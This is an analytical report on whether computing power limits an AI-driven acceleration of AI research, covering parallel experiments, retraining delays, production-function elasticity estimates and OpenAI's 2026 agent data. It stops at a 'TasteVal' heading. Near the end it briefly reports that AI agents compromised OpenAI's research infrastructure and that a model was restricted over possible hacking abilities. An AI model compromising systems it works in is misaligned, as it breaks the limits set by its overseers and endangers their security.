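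Azure's steps took about 350 times as long as this minimum, so it doesn't yet matter much. The volume of data that chips must exchange becomes a problem earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that on H100 clusters with ordinary network links, chips would start to sit idle in three-month runs larger than about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. Faster links could raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOP. Above about 10^31 FLOP, a three-month run would be impossible, however inefficiently the chips were used.

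Their formulas also imply that the shortest efficient training time grows with the square root of a run's compute. With ordinary links, it would be about six days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and three weeks for one of 10^27. These figures are rough because the underlying compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Larger batches would also shorten the times. But the figures suggest that a lab with unlimited H100s would still wait days or weeks for an efficient test at frontier scale.

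### Searching with many chips

*Random search* for good settings suits parallel hardware, because researchers choose many combinations at random and test them all at once. The older method, grid search, tries every combination of a few chosen values. With nine tests and two settings, a grid tries only three values of each setting, while random search tries nine, which helps if only one of the settings matters. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2012 that random search, using a small fraction of the computation, could find neural networks as good as or better than those found by grid search.

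Random search needs many more tests when only the very best settings will do. Sixty random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations. Reaching the same chance for the best 1% takes about 300 tests, and for the best 0.1% it takes about 3,000. A lab that can run 60 tests at once would need 50 times as much hardware to run all 3,000 at once, and the improvement from a top-5% setting to a top-0.1% one may be small.

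*Successive halving* saves compute by stopping weak runs early. Suppose a lab has 16 variants of a model, and training each one fully takes eight days on 1,000 chips. The lab trains all 16 for one day and drops the worse half. It trains the remaining eight for another day, the best four of those until the end of day four, and the best two of those to the end. This uses 40,000 chip-days, while training every variant fully would use 128,000. The final result still takes eight days, but half the chips are free after the first day. With the compute needed for 16 full runs, the lab could have started with 51 variants.

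Karnin, Koren and Somekh published the method in 2013 for a general problem of choosing between uncertain options, and Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to tuning machine-learning models in 2016. In 2018, Jamieson, Talwalkar and others reported that an extended version, Hyperband, was more than ten times as fast as competing methods on some problems. The original method can drop a variant that starts slowly but would finish best. Hyperband reduces this risk by giving some groups of variants longer before the first cut. A short first round could also eliminate a new architecture whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

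### Why tests in sequence teach more

A researcher who runs tests one after another can use each result to choose the next test. Suppose there are 1,024 possible values for a setting, one of them is best, and each test shows whether the best value is higher or lower than the one tested. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time rules out half of it, so ten tests find the best value. Ten tests run at the same time can only divide the range into 11 parts, which leaves about 93 possible values.

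| Tests run at once | Rounds needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

More hardware saves time here, but each further reduction takes much more of it. Running 31 tests at a time instead of one cuts the number of rounds from ten to two, but cutting it from two to one then takes 33 times as much hardware. Training a single model also has diminishing returns, since the model learns less from a batch of text processed in one step than from the same text spread over many steps.

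In principle, a lab can also shorten the chain of ten dependent ideas this way. If each test has two possible outcomes, and researchers know in advance what they would test after each, the chain has 1,023 possible tests. A lab with slightly more than a million chips could run them all in one week, then use the results to identify the ten tests it would have run in sequence. With ten possible outcomes per test, it would need over a billion tests. Researchers also think of some ideas only after seeing a result, and a lab can't test those in advance.

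A lab loses nothing by testing truly independent ideas in parallel. But the sum of the gains measured separately can overstate the combined benefit, so the lab may still need to add the successful ideas one at a time. In that case, more hardware shortens the initial screening much more than it shortens the work of combining the ideas.

### The longest wait

The final training run is usually the longest wait. It shows whether all the chosen methods work together at full size, and a lab can't use the finished model for research until the run ends. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading model's training run at about three months.

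Training runs have been getting longer, because a lab can use more compute by training for more days on the same chips. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

A training run can be too long, though, because a lab that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. If these improvements make a day of training G times as productive each year, a run that must end on a fixed date achieves the most when it lasts 1/ln(G) years. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes G about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. It expected the largest runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, labs would need more chips to keep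 training compute growing at the same rate.

### Would retraining stop an acceleration?

If AI takes over AI research, these months of training could hold back a software intelligence explosion. The AIs doing the research might find better algorithms within days but then have to wait for a new model to finish training before they could work any faster. Forethought argues that the wait would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

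It estimates that, ignoring retraining, software must double in quality about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. To double the speed of the whole cycle, the lab must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one doubling in training efficiency for a faster run instead of a more capable model. Doubling the cycle's speed then takes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration is about 20% slower. In a more extreme case, where each doubling of software quality would otherwise double the speed of progress, retraining makes acceleration take twice as long.

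The delay is much longer if AI automates research suddenly, at a time when training runs still take months. Forethought modelled this by splitting a fixed amount of compute evenly between research and continuous retraining. The table shows the months until software quality becomes infinite in the model, which stands in for progress reaching some other limit.

| Software doublings before progress doubles in speed | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
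|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at 57% with retraining and 56% without. But the model's estimate of the initial speed of progress already accounts for training time, so the comparison covers only later changes in speed. The model also includes many cases in which progress slows down, and in those cases retraining softens the slowdown because the lab can let its training runs grow longer again. The similar figures therefore don't show that a three-month wait wouldn't slow progress.

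The main workaround is to make training runs shorter. In Forethought's example, a lab could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut a run to a third of its length and give the model ten times as much effective compute. The lab would have good reason to shorten its runs, because if algorithms improved ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the formula for the best run length would give about one month instead of 8.6 months.

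Forethought notes that this works only if the lab can spread training over enough chips. Its model starts with a run of 10^29 FLOP that takes 100 days. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimates, H100s with ordinary links couldn't efficiently complete even that first run in 100 days. With very fast links, efficiency gains could shorten the run to about three days before sequential steps left many chips idle. Below that, halving the training time would take two doublings of efficiency instead of one. The cycle in Forethought's main estimate would then take seven doublings instead of six. Progress would still accelerate, but training times couldn't shrink towards zero as easily as Forethought suggests.

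Labs can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Forethought mentions fine-tuning, better prompts and better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. These methods can be quick. Li and colleagues, for example, raised a model's mathematics score in under nine hours. The methods may become slower as tasks get longer, because a language model generates one token at a time and extra chips do little to speed up a single long answer. Forethought also warns that returns might diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same.

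The simple estimate of a 20% slowdown assumes that research stops while a model trains, which overstates the delay because researchers keep running experiments on other chips. But the estimate also leaves out some delay, because it counts only one long run per generation of models. If a lab must first run a half-size test on the whole cluster to settle its methods, a 100-day wait becomes 150 days.

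## Economic models of compute as a limit on AI research

The estimates of how long retraining would delay an acceleration assume that AI researchers could keep making discoveries on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a lab gained a million capable AI researchers overnight but no new hardware for experiments. They could choose experiments more carefully, make them smaller and stop failing ones sooner, but they might eventually run out of such savings and have to wait for chips. Economists know the same problem from factories, where extra workers achieve little without extra machines, and several have applied their standard formula to AI labs.

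### The production function

The formula is a production function of the kind that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means progress ten times as fast as now. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at today's levels. With a = 0.5, a 1% increase in either compute or labour speeds up progress by about 0.5%.

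The remaining symbol, ρ (rho), sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is 2 and chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use about 2% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, and a lab can then keep speeding up its research by adding only one of them. They are complements when it is below 1, and the scarcer input eventually limits how fast research can go.

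Suppose AI raises research labour 900-fold while compute stays the same. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a), and with a = 0.5 progress is √900 = 30 times as fast. With the same a and ρ = −0.2, L^ρ is about 0.26 and the bracket is about 0.63, so progress is 0.63^(−5), or about 10, times as fast. At ρ = −1 the same increase in labour only doubles the pace. For any negative ρ, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows without limit, and the pace levels off at a^(1/ρ) times its original level.

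| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 30× | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |

With a = 0.5, the formula treats compute and labour alike, so the same numbers apply to a lab that gets 900 times the compute and no extra labour. At ρ = −1, growth in compute alone could at most double the pace of research. A low ρ therefore makes both inputs necessary, but it does not make compute more important than labour.

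### Forethought's case against a low ceiling

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a shortage of compute might soon limit a software intelligence explosion. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it took an example from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum of about six times the current pace.

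Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 forecasting model that included experiments, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepted the arithmetic but doubted that an estimate based on factories applies to AI research. By his account, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He thought the value for AI research was most likely between −0.2 and 0.

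Some of Davidson's reasons concern the quality of the factory estimates. These often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is as good a reason to distrust a ρ of −0.1 as a ρ of −0.4. Davidson also noted that estimates covering longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. He suggested that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a lab has to try a new way of doing research to find out whether it works, and the trial may need the same scarce chips.

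Davidson's point about the quality of labour is stronger. The factory studies measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, but an intelligence explosion would also bring cleverer and faster ones. He cited a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best employee as it would if they were all of median ability. A sixfold gain would already reach the table's ceiling for ρ = −0.4. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, which is a clear reason to expect such an effect in AI research. But eight people's guesses about a staff that no lab has ever had are weak evidence of the size of the effect.

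Davidson also found the ceilings hard to believe. He considered a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because unlimited brilliant researchers could optimise every part of the software, redesign the experiments and invent better methods. This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the dispute is about how much abundant thinking can achieve with limited hardware. Davidson acknowledged that a sceptic could accept that the maximum is low.

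He also argues that labs can improve AI in several ways, and that they need only one that doesn't use much compute. They might learn enough from small experiments, or build better scaffolding. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such progress could stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to zero, the total cost only halves. The researchers therefore expect progress to come in growth spurts.

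Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test that is consistent with this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors, by their own estimates, needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' result comes from a single run on a heavily optimised program, so it may be weak evidence about research with more room for new ideas.

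### Do experiments get cheaper?

Davidson's most important argument is that the same hardware can run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips if it tests models of the same ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near frontier scale are useful, and that these grow along with the largest models. Davidson replied that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

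This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on the number of such experiments. But it is based on the number the whole world could run, which is different from the number a leading lab could run. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about as fast as frontier training runs, so the number it could run may have stayed roughly constant. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the argument further, because if much of the measured progress came from using existing ideas in ever larger models, it could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments slowed the search for new ideas.

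Davidson also posted the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A reader pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the limiting input long ago, and labs should have lost interest in buying more chips. Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low ρ in the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has probably changed little or even fallen.

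Another commenter objected that chips had also become far cheaper relative to researchers, so labs would buy more compute per person even if compute and researchers were fairly poor substitutes. Measuring the elasticity of substitution requires comparing the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their relative prices.

### Estimates from four labs

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made that comparison in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, the formula implies that

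ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, w is the researchers' wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data therefore gives the elasticity. In this baseline version it came to 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. With a = 0.5, 900 times the labour would make progress about 300 times as fast.

The other version of their model replaces compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier experiments also grows.

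Both results come from the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of labs' research spending. Compute per operation had become much cheaper relative to wages, and buyers who spend a larger share of their money on a good as its price falls are using it in place of the other one. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages did. Since labs spent a larger share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, they evidently had trouble doing without them.

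The second result has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute. They applied OpenAI's reported one-to-three ratio of research to training compute to every lab in every year, which fixes the number of frontier experiments at one-third throughout. The regression is supposed to show how labs adjusted that number as prices changed, but it never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

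The baseline elasticity of 2.58 is also uncertain. It rests on 27 yearly observations, and much of the wage data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Headcounts include people who do no research, and the authors partly guessed which chips each lab was using. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to 1.49. A different method of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements rather than substitutes. The authors describe the estimates as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300 times the current pace, while the baseline implies no ceiling.

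Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They point out that if the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the elasticity, but the elasticity changes completely. That counts against the baseline, but it is weak support for the alternative because the alternative's key input is an assumption.

### Epoch AI's call for experiments

Epoch AI responded that neither side in the dispute had good enough data. Anson Ho and Whitfill, in a reply that Cunningham and colleagues cite, called for direct experiments on AI research. It is hard to separate the effects of labour and compute in historical records because labs were adding both at once, but an experiment could vary them independently.

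Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amounts of labour and compute given to research teams and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI workers as the labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking about a doubling of labour would reveal little about ρ, however. With a = 0.5, twice the labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 1.33 times as fast at ρ = −1. A manager's guess would have to be accurate to within about 6% to distinguish ρ = 0, where the speed of progress has no ceiling, from ρ = −1, where it can never more than double. With ten times the labour, the speedups would be 3.2 and 1.8, which are much easier to tell apart. Few labs could hire ten times as many people for a test, but they could run ten times as many AI agents. The findings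 would still have to be extrapolated a long way to 900 times the labour, and only a company with frontier-scale hardware could test whether they hold for its largest models.

Epoch AI is right that better data would help more than further argument over ρ. But the manufacturing figure it originally used is open to the same criticism as Davidson's preferred range, since neither comes from measurements of AI research. After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, and a range that wide seems appropriate to the evidence. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, which is about five years of progress at the recent rate.

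He also argued that a ρ of −0.2 instead of 0 would make little difference early in such an explosion, when total research labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. The production function supports this at the lower end, where tenfold labour gives a speed of 2.8 with a ρ of −0.2 and 3.2 with a ρ of 0. But at 900-fold, the speeds are 10 and 30.

### When software progress would sustain itself

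The production function gives the speed of research at one moment. In a software intelligence explosion, progress must also keep accelerating, even though good ideas become harder to find. The equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for compute slowdowns also works here, with total research effort Y in place of experiment compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × Y^λ

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*. If research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency, A, eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

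Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the efficiency of a lab's algorithms doubles its research labour. If experiments need no compute, research effort also doubles. In that case, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, progress on fixed hardware accelerates without limit if r is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, each improvement still helps with the next, but not enough to offset the next one's added difficulty, so progress slows. In reality, a physical limit would eventually stop any acceleration.

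*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges around these estimates are wide and extend well below 1 in two of the three areas. Using averages of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

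That calculation leaves out compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu worked out how the condition changes when experiments need a fixed stock of chips. The last row of the table follows from Davidson's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need.

| How labour and compute combine | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (ρ above 0) | r > 1 |
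| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | r × (1 − a) > 1 |
| Complements (ρ below 0) | Ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve (β below 0) |
| Any ρ, if experiments get cheaper as fast as algorithms improve | r > 1 |

If the inputs are complements and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall, an explosion is very unlikely. Research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then produce an explosion.

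The Cobb-Douglas case has no ceiling, but with a = 0.5 the condition becomes r > 2, and all three central estimates of r are below 2. The weight on compute, a, may also be higher than 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also show that a lab spending efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to its effect on research. If labs do so, that estimate implies that a is about two-thirds and r must exceed 3.

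r needs this discount only if the estimates describe what happens when labour and compute grow together, as both did in the past. In that case, only labour's share of the effect remains once compute stops growing. If the estimates describe labour alone, the discount would count the limit on compute twice. Forethought judged the returns comfortably high enough at ρ = 0, which is true only if the estimates describe labour alone or r is well above the central estimates.

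Chan and colleagues give a reason to lean towards the first reading. The data come from years of rapid growth in compute, so some gains that researchers credited to better software may have come from larger training runs, or been possible only because of them. If so, r would be lower with compute fixed. But they also list omissions that could make the estimate of r too low, such as improvements to post-training and scaffolding. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and conclude that an explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

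### Are AI researchers improving fast enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close current AI is to accelerating its own progress, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, so research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. To sustain an acceleration, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore more than double research effort, which means raising it by more than about 15% per point.

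Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that estimate is accurate, productivity rose by only about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve.

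The need for compute to run experiments widens the gap, because an engineer who works four times as fast still has to wait for chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and ρ = 0, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. This rough illustration shows why reports of dramatic personal productivity at AI labs can be consistent with a modest change in the pace of research.

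AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves experiments out of its model and examines whether fixed hardware could support enough AI labour for an intelligence explosion. It distinguishes capability, the range of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Without gains in capability, the tasks that only humans can do slow down the rest of the research. As AI learns to do more tasks, the lab has to spread the same AI labour over more of them unless efficiency also improves.

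Each kind of improvement has its own r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability, based on the growth of METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Including experiments would probably lower the share, because they are another input that a lab with fixed hardware can't easily expand.

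Compute may also affect the efficiency estimate. Tadepalli combines four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient, ranging from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The threefold figure comes from the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, which is closest to the quantity the economic model requires. The 9% figure counts only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that didn't depend on larger training runs. If progress on fixed hardware were that slow, the efficiency version of r would be about 0.1, and AI research could not sustain an acceleration however capable the AI models became.

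Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation of the same finding. Labs may have discovered algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning larger models. A lab that expected no new hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Past data can't show how many such algorithms exist, since no leading lab has had to look for them.

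### What substitution means for short timelines

People who expect AGI soon often combine the argument from growing hardware with the argument that AI researchers will soon be so numerous that progress will accelerate sharply. These arguments are in tension, because the more easily labour replaces compute, the more AI researchers can achieve without more compute, and the less a short timeline depends on hardware growth.

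The table uses the production function to show how strong this tension is if AI raises research labour 900-fold while a lab's experiment compute either stays fixed or triples each year for three years, growing 27-fold. All rows use a = 0.5, and the first uses Whitfill and Wu's baseline elasticity.

| ρ | 27 times the compute only | 900 times the labour only | Both | Gain from hardware once labour is abundant |
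|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 11× | 300× | 350× | 1.2× |
| 0 | 5× | 30× | 160× | 5× |
| −0.2 | 4× | 10× | 115× | 11× |
| −1 | 1.9× | 2× | 52× | 26× |

In the first row, an end to hardware growth would hardly slow a lab with abundant AI researchers. In the last row, it would leave such a lab's research at about twice today's pace instead of 52 times. Hardware growth is therefore most valuable when compute is hard to replace and AI labour is plentiful. Without plentiful AI labour, it does little in the last row, because human researchers couldn't make good use of the extra chips.

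A ceiling on research speed need not rule out a very short timeline. At ρ = −0.2, research could still run ten times as fast as today on fixed hardware, and a year at that pace might be enough if AGI is already close. Hardware also won't stay fixed for years. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and more experiments. That process can keep progress accelerating even when software improvements alone would not, but it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

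This changes if only frontier-scale experiments are useful. K is then the number of those experiments a lab has enough compute to run, so new hardware speeds up the search for better algorithms only if the lab's compute grows faster than the compute used in its largest run.

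## Evidence from AI labs on whether computing power limits research

Estimates of research speed from the production function depend on a guess about ρ, and people who run experiments may know better what slows them down. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, the company's compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the recent rate, and the copies run on extra chips, so they don't use any of that compute.

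### What five researchers expected

The researchers thought that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, far less than 900 times. Most said the main reason was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't help enormously. Another said the copies might improve many things, from a model's structure to its training data, but would still need chips to test each change.

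They did expect the copies to get more out of the chips by designing better experiments, catching mistakes earlier and stopping failed runs sooner. Small experiments would speed up most, because writing the code for one usually takes longer than running it. Large experiments would gain less, because labs already remove most bugs in smaller runs.

The researchers disagreed sharply about how much time they could save by running experiments at smaller scale. Those who expected the most from smaller experiments also expected the fastest progress overall:

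| Researcher | Speed-up from running experiments at smaller scale where possible | Overall speed-up, over the shortest period discussed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5× |
| 5 | 15% to 20% | 3× |
| 2 | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5× to 2× | 3.3× |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | 10× |
| 3 | 10× | 20× |

One interviewee gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as an example of an idea that tests on small models might miss. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

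In the production function with a = 0.5, these estimates correspond to values of ρ from about −1 to just below 0, most of the range that economists debate. The interviews support the view that compute would hold back an automated lab, but they don't establish whether the limit would be twice today's pace or twenty times.

The interviews are also weak evidence for other reasons. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks. They held the interviews before coding agents were useful for research, so the researchers were guessing about a way of working that nobody had tried. The answers may not be fully independent. The interviewer had evidently shared some earlier answers with one researcher, who was glad to hear that others had named compute as a limit because "a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

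The copies in the scenario also have only the skills of existing staff, so the estimates leave out the gains Davidson expected from smarter AI researchers.

### What OpenAI's experiment counts show

OpenAI has since tried a much smaller version of this scenario in practice. In October 2026, its AI agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The company published figures on its research in September and November.

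The September figures include OpenAI's August record for experiments per active experimenter, set while both its compute and the use of its coding agent, Codex, were growing. The record therefore doesn't show whether researchers had been short of labour, which agents would relieve, or of compute, which new chips would relieve. The count could also rise without either, because a researcher who replaces one large test with ten small ones runs more experiments on the same hardware.

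In a LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) read the charts in OpenAI's November report as showing that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, while researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July. If that reading is right, extra coding labour from agents had stopped producing many more experiments.

A shortage of chips would explain this well, but so would other causes. Researchers may have moved to larger experiments, lacked the time to study more results, or used the agents for work that doesn't lead to experiments. Grendel1209 took the chart as a reason to doubt METR's higher estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic.

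TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity is not the same as more progress. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's measurements since late 2024. That would be about 17% faster, but the two versions combine different tests, and OpenAI's compute was growing throughout.

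### What staff would give up to keep their agents

For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's people.

OpenAI staff would give up as much as 30% of their compute to have the agents, but this does not necessarily mean that the company has chips to spare, because they would give up an even larger share of their team, 40%. Since each is the most they would give up for the agents, the two losses must seem about equally bad to them. That implies a weight on compute of about 0.59 in the Cobb-Douglas version of the production function. This is a little below the two-thirds that labs' spending suggests, and it means that losing 1% of compute slows research more than losing 1% of people. It also implies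 that the agents make a team about 23% faster.

Both numbers are rough because they combine the median answers to two hypothetical questions, and the same people may not have given both medians. A team with less compute for only three months could postpone its large experiments and analyse old results. Agents can do some of the work of missing colleagues, which would make losing people seem less harmful than it was before agents existed. The changes are also too small to show whether research speed has a ceiling, as in the survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues suggested.

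The 23% is still surprisingly low for people who rely on agents so heavily. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers in another poll preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Agents can be worth more than an engineer and still speed up research only modestly if engineering isn't what limits it.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted a model

A security restriction at OpenAI gives some evidence of how the company uses compute that suddenly becomes free. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85%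 of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in that work, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other things to run, which fits the interviewee's account of a backlog. Restricting one model therefore doesn't necessarily slow a lab's research overall.

But the number of chips in use doesn't measure what researchers learn from them. Any company would rather use expensive chips for its second-best ideas than leave the chips idle. More compute would be very useful to OpenAI if those ideas were nearly as good as the Astra experiments, but it would add little if they were much worse, because OpenAI would already have been running its most valuable experiments.

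A few weeks earlier, the main constraint had been the lack of a secure place to run research, not a shortage of chips. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the software service that its training runs depended on, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with new restrictions, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. In August, compute moved easily from one model to another.

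### Which bottlenecks agents have relieved

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as agents remove other obstacles. Some of those obstacles seem to be shrinking. Several teams that have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments report falling attendance in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several days.

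Agents remain unreliable at other parts of the work. Between August and October, they completed 79% of requests to monitor training runs without human help, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write software for running finished models. Their success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, though some of the gain may come from changes in what researchers ask them to do.

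People also still supply most of the ideas. When OpenAI's researchers named main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

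Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce work that needs close checking before anyone runs it at larger scale. If so, agents can write code for many more experiments than the chips can run, but people still have to choose which ones to run. Better taste would then help a lab in the same way as more chips, because the lab would run fewer wasted experiments.

### TasteVal

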